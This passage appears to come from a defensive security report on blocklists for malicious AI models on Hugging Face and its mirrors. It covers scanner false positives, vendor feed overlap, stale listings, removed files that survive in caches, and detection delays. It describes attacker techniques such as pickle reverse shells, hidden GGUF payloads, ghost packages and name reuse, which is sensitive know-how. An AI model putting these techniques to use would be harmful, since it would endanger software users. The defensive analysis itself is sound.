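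Results for packages also depend on how researchers collect the lists. *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined ten sources and found that 80 percent of malicious packages each appeared in only one source. The largest overlap between two companies was 539 packages, between Phylum and Tianwen, a Chinese service, or 17 percent of Tianwen's list and 7 percent of Phylum's. However, the paper included only 179 packages from GitHub's advisories, where Guo and colleagues found more than 10,000. The paper's copy of that source was evidently far from complete, so the true share of packages with a single source is probably lower than 80 percent.

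None of these studies included models. Lists of malicious models might overlap more than ordinary threat feeds, because every vendor can scan the same public files on Hugging Face, whereas vendors that track malware often depend on what reaches their own customers. Disagreements about what counts as malicious would reduce this overlap. Checking each vendor's list for the 91 malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found would be one way to measure the overlap.

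### Combining several lists

A company with two feeds can block everything on either list or only what is on both. With the feeds that Bouwman and colleagues studied, blocking only the shared entries would have removed 87 percent of the first vendor's indicators and nearly 99 percent of the second's. Blocking everything on either list keeps all the correct entries but also both vendors' mistakes.

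Before combining the lists, the company has to work out which entries refer to the same model. One vendor might list `example-org/reader` by repository and commit, as Socket does, and another might list only the SHA-256 of its weights, as HiddenLayer's article would allow. While the repository is online, anyone can match the two entries by looking up the file's hash at that commit. After Hugging Face removes the repository, the merged list may contain two entries for one model with nothing to connect them. If the first vendor later withdrew its entry, the other vendor's entry would remain and could still block the file.

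Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds and found that they preferred small, carefully selected lists, which took up less of their analysts' time. They worried about false alarms but rarely about threats a feed had missed. That preference makes sense for a team that investigates every alert by hand. But a download proxy refuses files automatically, so a longer list creates extra work mainly when it blocks something an employee needs.

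## Wrong and disputed listings

Whether a blocklist disrupts legitimate work depends largely on what its publisher counts as a threat. Lists of unsafe models mix hostile code, harmless demonstrations by researchers, files in formats that could carry code, and ordinary models that use a function attackers also use.

### What each definition blocks

Demonstrations are harder to classify than malware such as a password stealer, which nobody disputes should be listed. Hugging Face publishes a demonstration itself, hf-internal-testing/unsafe-model, and marks its 751-byte weights file as unsafe because the file refers to Python's `exec` function. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes Karlo Zanki of the security company ReversingLabs, who thought two models looked more like a proof of concept than an active attack.

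An author's "research" label does not prove that a model is harmless. Zhao and colleagues found that the reverse shells in star23's "research" models pointed to addresses in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. Even if a model is only a demonstration, blocking it disrupts little, because few people need one for their work.

Blocking risky functions or formats costs much more. The table applies four rules to the 705,991 models that Zhao and colleagues examined in 2024.

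| Rule | Models blocked | Effect on the 91 malicious models |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile code only | Fewer than 91 | Lets demonstrations through |
| Hostile code and demonstrations | 91 | Blocks all |
| Any risky function or feature | At most 3,960 | Blocks all |
| Any pickle-type format | Up to 362,589 | Misses 15 Keras models |

`getattr` has 3,775 uses in models, none of them malicious, and accounts for nearly all of the difference between the second and third rules. Zhao and colleagues' search produced only 78 other results in pickle-type files, and they found 76 malicious models of that type. Ignoring `getattr` would therefore have removed thousands of false alarms, apparently without missing any malicious models, but attackers who knew about such a rule could exploit it.

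A ban on pickle would affect fewer popular new models than the table suggests. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Only 9.3 percent used pickle, but these included models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and one had 7.2 million downloads a month. PyTorch's restricted loader is milder than a ban, but it still prevents 15 percent of files on Hugging Face from loading, according to *SafePickle* (2026).

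### Why most alarms can be wrong

Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner can raise mostly false alarms. This would happen if a scanner detected all 91 malicious models in Zhao and colleagues' collection and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent (an assumed rate, not a measured one) of the harmless ones.

false alarms = 0.001 × (705,991 − 91) ≈ 706

share of alarms that are right = 91 / (91 + 706) ≈ 11%

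The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,059 | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 706 | 11% |
| 0.01% | 71 | 56% |

For most alarms to be right, the rate would have to be below about 0.013 percent, or one harmless model in 7,800.

Measured false-alarm rates are much higher, although they cover only pickle files. Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless files, and it flagged 177 of them. The sample was unusual, since Hugging Face had no scan result for most of the files and had wrongly marked the other 21 as unsafe. The team's own scanner, DITTO, uses a language model to judge what each suspicious function does. It wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of 959 harmless files. At that rate, it would raise about 2,500 false alarms on the pickle-type models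 in Zhao and colleagues' collection, compared with 76 correct ones.

An analyst could review 797 alarms in a few weeks and keep only the correct ones. A proxy that acts on unreviewed alarms would also block all 706 harmless models. Companies would do better to block only what an analyst or a second system has confirmed, and to log the rest.

The number of files blocked also depends on which warning levels trigger a block. Qin and colleagues' study included 8,859 pickle files with results from Hugging Face's pickle scanner, which rated 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Blocking only the "unsafe" files would affect 0.2 percent of them, and blocking the "caution" files too would affect 34 percent. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found none malicious.

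Most of the 21 were versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. YOLO files use `getattr` to rebuild parts of the network. Hugging Face marks one such file, `test-yolo-model.pt`, as unsafe and lists the 22 functions and classes it refers to. Almost all are ordinary network parts, such as `Conv` and `MaxPool2d`. The list includes `getattr` but not what it fetches, so a user cannot tell from the page whether the warning is right.

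### JFrog's 96 percent

JFrog uses the figure of more than 96 percent for two different claims. In its March 2025 article, JFrog says it analysed all the models that Hugging Face then marked as "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and found that more than 96 percent were false positives. In the accompanying press release, JFrog (2025) says its scanner "eliminates more than 96% of false positives produced by other scanners".

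The share of a scanner's warnings that are wrong is different from the share of other scanners' wrong warnings that it removes. Suppose other scanners mark 1,000 models as unsafe. If 96 percent of the warnings are wrong, 960 of the models are harmless and 40 are malicious. A scanner that removes 96 percent of the wrong warnings still flags about 38 harmless models. Even if it catches all 40 malicious ones, almost half of its warnings are wrong.

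The claim about other scanners is plausible and consistent with Qin and colleagues' result, in which all 21 warnings were wrong. However, their sample was small and consisted of popular models, which are less likely to be malicious. The claim about JFrog's own scanner has less outside support.

JFrog criticises other scanners for flagging every Keras model with a Lambda layer, whatever code the layer contains. It says that more than 28,000 models were labelled "suspicious", including one with 3 million monthly downloads, and that users had started to ignore the label. But JFrog's own scanner made the same mistake in an experiment described in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). The researchers uploaded Keras models with a Lambda layer that did nothing. Protect AI's scanner labelled them "suspicious", and JFrog's labelled them "unsafe", with an explanation that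 mentioned malicious code.

### When scanners disagree

JFrog says that it and Hugging Face each flag some models that the other does not. Hugging Face acknowledges on its page about the JFrog scanner that code in model weights "is not always malicious".

When its scanners return different verdicts, Hugging Face displays the most severe one. In the Keras experiment, this rule led to the harmless Lambda models being labeled "unsafe" overall. The same rule helped flag a malicious Keras file that JFrog's scanner caught but Protect AI's missed.

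A company that runs several scanners faces the same trade-off. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source scanners at eBay on 70 malicious and 65 harmless test cases. One of them, ModelAudit, flagged all 70 malicious cases but also 60 of the harmless ones. Adding the other two scanners could not improve detection or remove the false alarms. Another, ModelScan, gave only correct verdicts, but it gave them in just 67 cases and left 48 malicious ones undecided. A proxy that treated "no verdict" as "safe" would have let those 48 through.

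Lan and colleagues built the test files themselves, and most of the harmless ones used custom code for saving and loading. The 60 out of 65 figure is therefore not an estimate for Hugging Face. They also point out that whether a warning is correct depends on what a policy is meant to block. All 60 files contained something that could run code, so the warnings would be correct for a company that wanted to block that ability, but wrong for one that wanted to block only malicious files.

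### Flagged models in public software

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) measured how widely developers use flagged models. They searched public GitHub code, software packages and Hugging Face for 16,977 model names taken from Protect AI's Insights DB in January 2026.

| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
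| Repositories that produce packages | 68 | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Base models for fine-tuning | 136 | 419 derived models, with 22,963 downloads |
| Hugging Face Spaces (web applications) | 657 | 1,239 applications |

Insights DB had also flagged 43 of the 419 derived models. The most widely reused base model was Ultralytics/YOLO11, with 100 direct derivatives.

A program that mentions a model by name may never load it. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 occurrences, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. But the search also missed programs that assemble a model's name from parts.

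Nguyen and colleagues then looked at how 1,156 Python files used flagged models. None of the recurring patterns they extracted included a check of the model's hash or origin before loading it. They also found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its reported weakness, and judged 553 of them unsafe.

That result probably overstates the danger. Nguyen and colleagues count a call to `torch.load` as unsafe if the programmer left out the `weights_only` setting, but recent versions of PyTorch apply this protection by default, so some of these programs would be safe. Many of the 16,977 models may also be harmless, because Protect AI defines a threat broadly.

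### A flagged model with 655,000 downloads

Apart from test models, the most widely used flagged model is lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student, which classifies text as positive or negative. It has more than 655,000 downloads. Nguyen and colleagues found 594 references to it in 449 GitHub repositories, including Spark NLP, a language-processing library, and Activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks. The model also appears in 82 Spaces, and 24 other models are derived from it.

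Insights DB flagged the classifier because loading its pickle file can run code. Nguyen and colleagues say an attack is possible but do not identify any hostile instructions in the file. Hundreds of projects have a serious problem if the code is hostile. If it is harmless, a company that blocked every flagged model would lose a useful classifier and break any software that downloaded it through the proxy.

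A company that depends on the model could have an analyst read the pickle's instructions, which takes much less time than replacing the model. It could also convert the weights to safetensors on an isolated machine and block only the original pickle. Four of the 24 derived models already use safetensors.

### 16,977 or 51,700 flagged models

The number of flagged models in Nguyen and colleagues' study is a third of the 51,700 that Protect AI itself had reported nine months earlier. Neither source explains the difference.

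Protect AI may have counted each version of a model separately. Its scans covered an average of 3.2 versions per repository, and dividing 51,700 by 3.2 gives about 16,000, close to the later figure. In that case, it flagged about 1.2 percent of versions, and the apparent rate of 3.7 percent of repositories would be too high.

The match could be a coincidence. It would mean the number of flagged models barely grew in nine months, while Hugging Face grew quickly. Protect AI might also have changed its rules or removed entries, or the researchers might have collected only part of the database. Without a list of the 51,700 models, nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

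### Getting a listing corrected

A waiver lets one company use a wrongly listed model, but the listing stays in place for everyone else. Somebody has to persuade the organisation that made the listing to remove it.

How to report a wrong listing is not always obvious, even to security professionals. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, found an "unsafe" warning on its model for rating software flaws. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, it asked Hugging Face how to report the mistake. Someone who was unsure of the procedure replied, pointing to a documentation page with an email address. According to that page, Hugging Face maintains its lists of safe and unsafe functions on a best-effort basis.

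Publishers of datasets have had similar trouble, and their cases show how scanner faults can look like threats:

- In *Dataset flagged as unsafe due to false positive*, a user could not publish a dataset because of a ClamAV warning. VirusTotal and a local copy of the antivirus program found nothing. The warning disappeared after about two days, and a reply blamed a brief problem with ClamAV on Hugging Face's side.
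- *Why our dataset have unsafe files?* concerns 267 compressed text files marked as unsafe. The supposed virus was an error message saying that the scanner could not write to a file. A new scan reduced the number to 27.
- When afmck, in *🚩 Report*, asked for a review of a flagged file, one reply said that marking it as safe was probably impossible because the process was automated.

Hugging Face scans at each commit, so an owner can trigger a new scan with a small edit to the README. This helps after a temporary fault but not if the scanner's rule is wrong. An owner can also replace a flagged pickle with a safetensors file, although the pickle remains in earlier revisions.

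Exemptions, like blocks, can be narrow. Hugging Face excluded its own text dataset FineWeb from the scanners that had wrongly flagged it. According to *Exact copy of this dataset on HuggingFace*, a user who then uploaded a version without duplicate rows got warnings on 218 files, because the exemption covered only the FineWeb repository and not the same text elsewhere.

Other companies can check a disputed label without waiting for Hugging Face. Mend, which sells software for finding security flaws, reviews the "unsafe" labels and tells its customers which ones it considers false positives, according to its *Hugging Face Unsafe Models* page. Customers of other vendors would still see the original label.

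### Finding stale entries

An entry can become wrong when the repository changes, when its name passes to a new owner, or when a better scanner clears the file. Scan dates help identify such entries. Palo Alto Networks' Insights DB lists the model fiojanea/Esan_testi as "suspicious", last scanned on 6 June 2026. The record for Realgon/distilbert_sst5_padding100model still showed a last scan in November 2024 after the database had moved to Palo Alto Networks' website.

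An old date is a reason to check an entry, though the entry may still be correct. An administrator could start with the entries that cause the most refusals or waiver requests, since mistakes in those do the most harm. For each one, the administrator would compare the scan date with the latest commit, check that the account still has the same owner, and run a current scanner on the listed file.

A hash entry needs less checking because the file it identifies cannot change, although the judgement about that file can. Qin and colleagues disagreed with one such judgement in a collection of malicious models that other researchers had published. They read the instructions in `twitter-roberta-base-sentiment.bin`, ran it in a sandbox and concluded that it was harmless, so they left it out of their own collection. A blocklist built from the original collection would still block it.

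The disappearance of a repository is not a good reason to delete its entry, because copies of the file may remain elsewhere.

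## Removed models that remain in mirrors and caches

When Hugging Face removes a malicious repository, its servers stop supplying the files, but existing copies elsewhere remain. If it removed `example-org/reader` on a Wednesday, a public mirror or a company's download proxy that had copied the repository on Monday might continue to offer it, and anyone who had downloaded the files would still have them. Nobody appears to have published a count of removed models that remain in such places. Researchers have studied the same problem in software packages, where malware has stayed available for months after its discovery.

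### Why copies outlast the original

To match a registry, a mirror has to fetch new files and delete those the registry has removed, but some mirrors only fetch. Certain synchronisation programs let the operator choose between only adding files and matching the source exactly. Only adding is more cautious, because a fault at the registry then cannot wipe the mirror. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) notes that mirrors built with Bandersnatch, a common program for copying PyPI, may not carry out deletions. Bandersnatch has a separate command that removes leftover files, but the operator has to run it.

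Registries also remove packages in different ways, and a mirror has to handle each one. Gu, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Package Related Security Threats in Software Registries*, monitored six package registries and 17 mirrors for a year from January 2021. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, keeps a malicious package's files but blocks requests for them with error 403. Users could still download 233 of these packages from Huawei's mirror and 222 from the mirror run by Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud service, because the mirrors had not copied the block. npm replaces a malicious package with a placeholder numbered 0.0.1-security. Aliyun's npm mirror still had other versions of 1,210 packages that npm had marked as malicious.

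Some registries let an author "unlist" a package, which hides it from the index without deleting it. Anyone who requests the exact version number still gets the file. A program with a fixed version or a saved download address may never check the index, so unlisting may not stop it from downloading the file.

Gu and colleagues use the term "ghost package" for a package that remains in a mirror after it is removed from the registry, and they describe how an attacker could create one on purpose. The attacker publishes a malicious package, waits for the mirror to copy it, and then deletes the original. Security companies that scan only the registry may never see it. A second, harmless-looking package can then list the ghost package as a dependency, so installing the second package also installs the malicious one.

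The Python package pydspace contained no hostile code but required matlabengineforpython, a malicious package that PyPI had removed nine months earlier. Installing pydspace from PyPI therefore failed, but installing it from the Douban or Tsinghua University mirrors, which still had the removed package, also installed the malware. The author of pydspace may or may not have planned this.

A model can also depend on another model. The harmless-looking zpbrent/transfo-xl loaded its hostile code from a second model, zpbrent/reuse. If Hugging Face had removed only zpbrent/reuse, a mirror with a copy of that model could have kept the attack working.

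### Go modules in the public proxy

Google runs a public proxy for the programming language Go that keeps a copy of each module version it fetches. A module is Go's equivalent of a package. The copies ensure that developers can still build a program in the same way years later, even if the original code has disappeared from GitHub, but they also preserve malware.

*Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) studied a campaign in which attackers copied legitimate Go modules, added code that downloaded and ran malware, and republished them under other owners' names. The study took 12.3 million entries from the Go module proxy's index and kept modules that shared a name with another owner's module and had first appeared in March 2025 or later, which left 60,232 candidates. Its scanner flagged 2,297 of them, and a manual check removed eight legitimate installers, leaving 2,289 malicious versions.

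By August 2025, the repositories behind 1,586 of these versions were no longer visible on GitHub. Bae and Yagemann had fetched 1,577 of the versions (99.4 percent) from the proxy. They call this a minimum because they got the other nine from GitHub and could not confirm that the proxy had them.

However, they made those downloads in July, before the August check, and did not systematically repeat them afterwards. The 99.4 percent figure therefore shows that the proxy had copies of nearly all the modules that later disappeared from GitHub, but not that it still served them after they disappeared. A high figure was also likely because the sample came from the proxy's own index.

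In a smaller test, the GitHub repositories behind 74 of the malicious versions had disappeared by June, and the proxy still supplied all 74 in July.

Some deleted repositories leave no copy behind. Bae and Yagemann also searched GitHub by hand and found 2,113 malicious repositories. They conclude that the 1,723 absent from the proxy sample had never reached the proxy. Deleting one of these from GitHub would have ended public downloads, apart from any copies in private proxies.

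After the researchers reported their findings on the campaign, GitHub removed 684 repositories that were still online. Google's Go team separately dealt with 1,377 module versions, about 60 percent of the total.

### Malicious packages in PyPI mirrors

The 2023 PyPI study reports that 72.34 percent of malicious packages persisted long after discovery, but "long" is relative to how long each package took to be discovered. For each of 861 packages, Guo, Xu and colleagues compared the time from release to discovery with the time from discovery to the last recorded download. The second period was longer for 622 packages (72.24 percent, by division). A package discovered after one day and last downloaded two days later would therefore count as persistent, while one discovered after two years and last downloaded a year after that would not.

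The study also found that 40 percent of the packages were downloaded more than two months after discovery, which is clearer evidence of persistence. One of the 861, colorwed, was downloaded 1,605 times after discovery. These numbers come from PyPI's download records, which include downloads by mirrors, so they do not measure what users received from the mirrors.

The team searched 14 mirrors for 2,035 malicious packages. The table compares the results for five of those mirrors with the counts from PackageIntel, a later project that turned articles about malicious packages into database records. Guo and colleagues scanned the mirrors in spring 2024 as part of PackageIntel.

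| Mirror | 2023 study: packages found, out of 2,035 | PackageIntel, 2024: packages found |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 1,661 (82%) | 781 |
| Beijing Foreign Studies University (BFSU) | 1,638 (80%) | 9 |
| Tencent | 1,362 (67%) | 168 |
| Douban | 369 (18%) | 53 |
| Aliyun | 5 (0.2%) | 1 |

The percentages from 2023 are probably too high to apply to malicious packages in general. When PyPI had already deleted a package, the team looked for a copy in the Tsinghua, Tencent, Aliyun and Douban mirrors, so the sample excluded packages that had disappeared everywhere. Kakao's mirror in South Korea, which was not one of these sources, had 224 of the packages, or 11 percent.

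The two columns also come from different lists of packages, so the lower numbers in 2024 do not prove that the mirrors improved. Aliyun's low counts suggest that a large PyPI mirror can stay nearly free of known malware, although the same company's npm mirror did badly in 2021.

Mirror operators may not know what to delete. Guo and colleagues note that PyPI sends mirrors no formal notice when it removes a malicious package. IntelliRadar, which appears to be a later name for PackageIntel, has published two operators' replies to its reports. Tsinghua's team wrote that most of the listed packages no longer existed on PyPI, but the synchronisation mechanism had prevented their deletion from its mirror. The team was using other tools to remove them in batches. Tencent replied that it had cleaned its mirror and asked whether it could get an up-to-date list automatically.

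The researchers' total passed 2,000 packages after another scan in January 2025. Some may be duplicates, because Douban's mirror redirects to Tencent's and BFSU's redirects to Tsinghua's.

### Shai-Hulud 2.0 in company caches

Private copies can cause infections after the public ones are gone. In November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread through npm packages, stealing passwords and access keys and publishing them in new GitHub repositories. npm removed the malicious packages quickly. But according to Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*, 100 to 200 new repositories with stolen data appeared every day for the next month.

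Wiz, a cloud security company, traced about 5 percent of these late infections to private registries and caches. Some companies' internal registries had kept the malicious packages and supplied them to developers for weeks. At the daily rate Wiz reported, that would be roughly 150 to 300 repositories over the month.

More than 90 percent of the infections came from version 1.0.1 of asyncapi-preview, an extension for code editors. The extension's registry had withdrawn this malicious version and gone back to 1.0.0, but code editors update only to a higher version number, so those with 1.0.1 installed kept it. After the developers published a clean version, 1.1.0, on 24 December, new infections fell to a handful a day within five days.

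Private caches were therefore a small part of the problem, but they show how a removal can fail to reach a company. Wiz names Artifactory and Nexus as examples of private registries. Either could also keep supplying a removed Hugging Face model if it did not recheck its cache.

Software can also bypass the registry by using caches on individual computers. npm normally checks versions against the registry, but two of its settings make it use local copies first, and companies often turn these on to speed up automated builds. Hugging Face's download library has an offline mode that loads models from the cache folder without contacting the server. Even outside that mode, the library can reuse a cached file without contacting the server if the program requests a specific commit. Pinning a commit protects against namespace reuse, but it can therefore also hide a model's removal from Hugging Face.

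Wiz recommends that companies apply the public registry's removals to their own registries, which often requires custom software. It also recommends searching caches for packages that are no longer publicly available.

### Mirrors of Hugging Face and other model hubs

Several services mirror Hugging Face models, mainly for users in China. HF-Mirror describes itself as a public-interest project that mirrors the huggingface.co domain to help developers in China download models quickly and reliably. Users can download files from its website or set `HF_ENDPOINT` to its address. Sufy's *Huggingface 镜像站* ("Hugging Face mirror site") is another public mirror that works the same way.

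Other software sends users to these services. MindNLP's *Use mirror to download models and datasets* explains how to choose a mirror for all downloads or for a single model. According to *Download Sources*, Xinference, a program for running models, switches to a different hub, ModelScope, when it detects that the computer's language is Simplified Chinese. A user could therefore receive a model from ModelScope without choosing that hub.

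Organisations can also run their own mirrors, as Ant Group did. Olah, a free program from vtuber-plan, saves files from Hugging Face and serves later requests from its cache. Its administrator decides which repositories users can reach and which Olah may cache.

ModelScope and OpenCSG are separate hubs with their own accounts and uploads, though the same model often appears on several hubs. CNCF's *The problem* (2026) calls Hugging Face and ModelScope the two largest sources of AI models. Siddiq and colleagues counted 3,863 new OpenCSG repositories with custom code in August 2024, a jump they attribute to a new feature that could import thousands of repositories from other sites.

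Those copies can be copied again. OpenCSG's software, CSGHub, lets a company run its own hub. According to OpenCSG's *Multi-Source Synchronization*, the free edition copies models from OpenCSG's public site, and the paid edition can use other sources. OpenCSG's *Using Multi-Source Synchronization* shows that an administrator starts the copying by pressing a button on the model's page. A malicious model could therefore pass from Hugging Face to OpenCSG and then to a company's hub. If Hugging Face removed the model, OpenCSG and then the company would have to remove it too, and the company's removal might depend on an administrator who has no reason to look at the model again.

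| Service | Type | How it gets models |
|---|---|---|
| HF-Mirror, Sufy | Public mirrors | Probably on request, since a full copy of Hugging Face would be very expensive |
| Olah | Software for a private mirror | On first request, then from its cache |
| ModelScope | Separate hub | Uploads by users |
| OpenCSG | Separate hub | Uploads by users and bulk copying |
| CSGHub | Software for a company's own hub | Copying that an administrator starts |

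It is unclear how these services respond when Hugging Face removes a model. A mirror that fetches files on request might check the repository on Hugging Face each time, receive a "not found" error and pass it on. If it cached the earlier responses along with the files, it could keep serving the model. Requests for a specific commit seem more likely to succeed after a removal, because a commit's contents are fixed and a mirror need not check them for changes.

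Malicious models can also survive on other hubs that don't scan for them. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented malware scanning on ModelScope or OpenCSG as of October 2025.

The closest evidence on models comes from Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. They ran newly uploaded models in a monitored environment and found 41 malicious ones among 105,000 on Hugging Face, but none among 30,000 on ModelScope or 10,000 on Kaggle. At Hugging Face's rate, about 12 of the ModelScope models and four of the Kaggle models would have been malicious. This suggests that attackers publish mainly on Hugging Face, and that other users were not copying many of the malicious models to the other two hubs at the time.

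The scan covered only models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and Ali and Case did not report searching other sites for copies of the 41 models. Hugging Face removed one of them, the fake Qwen2 model, within two days of their report, but a mirror would have had time to save a copy before then.

A researcher could measure how long mirrors keep removed models by using a harmless test file instead of malware. They would upload the file to Hugging Face, download it once through each mirror, delete the original, and then request the file from every mirror each day. Repeating the test with a branch name and with a commit ID would show whether requests pinned to a commit worked for longer.

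### One hash for every copy

Copies often have different names and addresses. The weights of `example-org/reader` might be on HF-Mirror under the same repository name but a different domain, on ModelScope under another account, and on a laptop in a folder called "test". Blocking a copy by location requires finding it first, but a single SHA-256 entry identifies every unchanged copy, including those nobody has found yet.

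A threat-feed entry works only where a product checks it. An employee who sets `HF_ENDPOINT` to HF-Mirror bypasses the company's download proxy, and a firewall rule for huggingface.co would not stop the download. The company would have to block the mirror's domain too, or rely on an endpoint security product.

A proxy that downloads models from a mirror could check the SHA-256 that the mirror reports, but a faulty or malicious mirror could report the wrong one. The check is more reliable if the proxy computes the hash from the downloaded file.

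The check is most useful at the mirror, where one deletion protects every user. Tencent's request for an automatic list suggests that some operators would welcome such a feed. Bae and Yagemann propose a machine-readable record for Go that gives each removed module's path, version and time of removal. Hugging Face could publish a similar record with the SHA-256 hash of each removed file, so that mirrors would not have to work out which files were removed because of malware.

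### What a mirror operator would do with an entry

Suppose a mirror operator receives an entry for the weights of `example-org/reader` after Hugging Face has removed the repository. The operator would first search the mirror's stored hashes. If the mirror keeps the Git LFS pointers, the operator can search a database of their hashes, which should take seconds. Reading every file instead would take about two days at one gigabyte per second for the 179.4 terabytes that Zhao and colleagues examined. For small scripts, the operator would need to compute SHA-256 hashes once and save them, or search by Git hash if the entry includes one.

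The search might find the file in several repositories and old revisions. The operator would quarantine it in all of them, so that the mirror refused every request for it but analysts could still examine a copy. The operator would also clear temporary copies from any delivery servers and add the hash to a list that the synchronisation program checks. Otherwise, the mirror might fetch the file again from another account that still offers it.

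On a mirror with storage like Xet, the operator should block the file without deleting its chunks, since clean models may need them.

Next, the operator would search the download logs for everyone who had received the file. On a company's internal mirror, a download can usually be traced to an employee, and the security team can check that person's computer. A public mirror's logs may contain only IP addresses, many of which belong to whole companies or universities. Its operator could publish a notice with the repository name, the hash and the dates when the file was available, so that users could search their own caches.

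Without a threat feed, an operator could look for repositories that have disappeared from Hugging Face, but this would find many harmless models as well as removed malware. In their year of monitoring, Gu and colleagues found 51,387 packages in Douban's PyPI mirror and 32,616 in Tsinghua's that PyPI no longer had and whose names anyone could have registered again. Antivirus software and manual checks found nothing malicious among them. Authors delete their work for many reasons, and some users rely on mirrors to preserve it.

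Leaving such packages in place is also risky, because an attacker could register an abandoned name on PyPI and upload a malicious package, which the mirror would then copy over the harmless one. Gu and colleagues confirmed this with harmless test packages. A model mirror could face the same problem if someone registers a deleted author name on Hugging Face. The mirror's operator could prevent this by pausing synchronisation of any repository that disappears and later returns until someone has checked whether the owner is the same.

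## Newly published models and the delay before listing

The exposure window is the time from a malicious file's publication until a given proxy starts to refuse it. During this time a blocklist gives no protection, however accurate its entries are. The window is the sum of four delays:

exposure window = time to detect + time to verify + time to publish + time to synchronise

Detection ends when a scanner or a person first flags the file, and verification ends when an analyst or a second system confirms that it is malicious. The vendor then publishes an entry, which the customer's proxy has to receive. In the following example, all times are assumed. An attacker uploads `example-org/reader` at 9:00 on a Monday.

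| Delay | What happens | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The vendor's four-hourly scan reaches the file | Monday 13:00 | 4 hours |
| Verify | An analyst confirms that the code is hostile | Monday 16:00 | 3 hours |
| Publish | The vendor adds an entry to its feed | Monday 17:00 | 1 hour |
| Synchronise | The company's proxy fetches its daily update | Tuesday 02:00 | 9 hours |

The window lasts 17 hours, and more than half of the delay occurs on the customer's side. Updating the proxy every hour would shorten the window by at least eight hours, while the vendor could shorten it by at most four by scanning continuously. A proxy that queries the vendor's database at each request has almost no synchronisation delay, except for files already in its cache.

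Skipping verification would save three hours, but customers would then lose access to every harmless model that the scanner flagged by mistake.

### Models waiting for a scan

In 2025, Cisco wrote that Hugging Face added a new model every 7 seconds on average. At that rate, about 2,060 models arrive between two scans four hours apart. A model uploaded at a random moment waits two hours on average for the next scan.

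More recent figures are much lower. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's report that the number of public models rose by 530,000 in about seven months. That is an average increase of one model every 35 seconds, or about 420 in four hours.

The two rates probably measure different things. A new model every 7 seconds would add 4.5 million a year, more than Hugging Face holds today. Cisco's figure may include datasets and web applications. The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast* gives an earlier rate of one new "repository" every 10 seconds, and a repository can be a model, a dataset or a web application. The growth figure, however, leaves out models that their owners deleted or never made public. The true number of new models in four hours is probably between 420 and 2,060.

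Very few new models are malicious. In spring 2026, Ali and Case found that about one new upload in 2,560 was malicious. At that rate, the roughly 2,500 new models a day would include about one malicious model. These numbers leave out changes to old repositories, which scanners also have to check.

### How long known models went unnoticed

Nobody seems to have measured exposure windows for models systematically. The known cases mostly show the first delay, detection, and it varies enormously.

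| Malicious models | Time online before discovery | Recorded downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Two "nullifAI" models, found in January 2025 | Apparently more than eight months | Not reported |
| Six repositories from anthfu, April 2026 | 13 days | Not reported |
| Fake Qwen2, March 2026 | About three days | 108 |
| Two GGUF models from Mir2k, November 2026 | Four days and two days | 1,946 |
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter, May 2026 | Under 18 hours | About 244,000, probably inflated |
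| Fake Llama model and related repositories, November 2026 | Less than a day | No known victims |

The table can include only models that somebody eventually found, so it says nothing about malicious models that are still online and unnoticed.

ReversingLabs found the nullifAI models, each of which opened a reverse shell. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* estimated from screenshots of the repositories that they had been online for more than eight months. Hugging Face had scanned at least one of them, and neither Protect AI's scanner nor ClamAV had reported a problem. ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and then improved its pickle scanner.

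A faster feed would barely have shortened that window, because detection took up nearly all of it. The four file hashes that ReversingLabs published were also all SHA-1, so a product that matches only SHA-256 cannot use them. After the removal, only people with copies of the files could compute the SHA-256 values.

Discovery was much quicker in the November 2026 case that JFrog reported. According to ThreatRoundup, a new account published a fake "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" on 24 November, and five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second malicious model. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the second model, but Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day.

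The Mir2k models, whose GGUF files had a Windows program hidden after the weights, changed after they were uploaded. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, dates the uploads to 22 and 24 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that the attacker changed the chat template only on 26 November, the day of Düzgün's scan. People who downloaded the models before then received the hidden program but not the text that tells users to run it. Their files have different hashes from the later ones, so a list of only the final versions' hashes would not match them.

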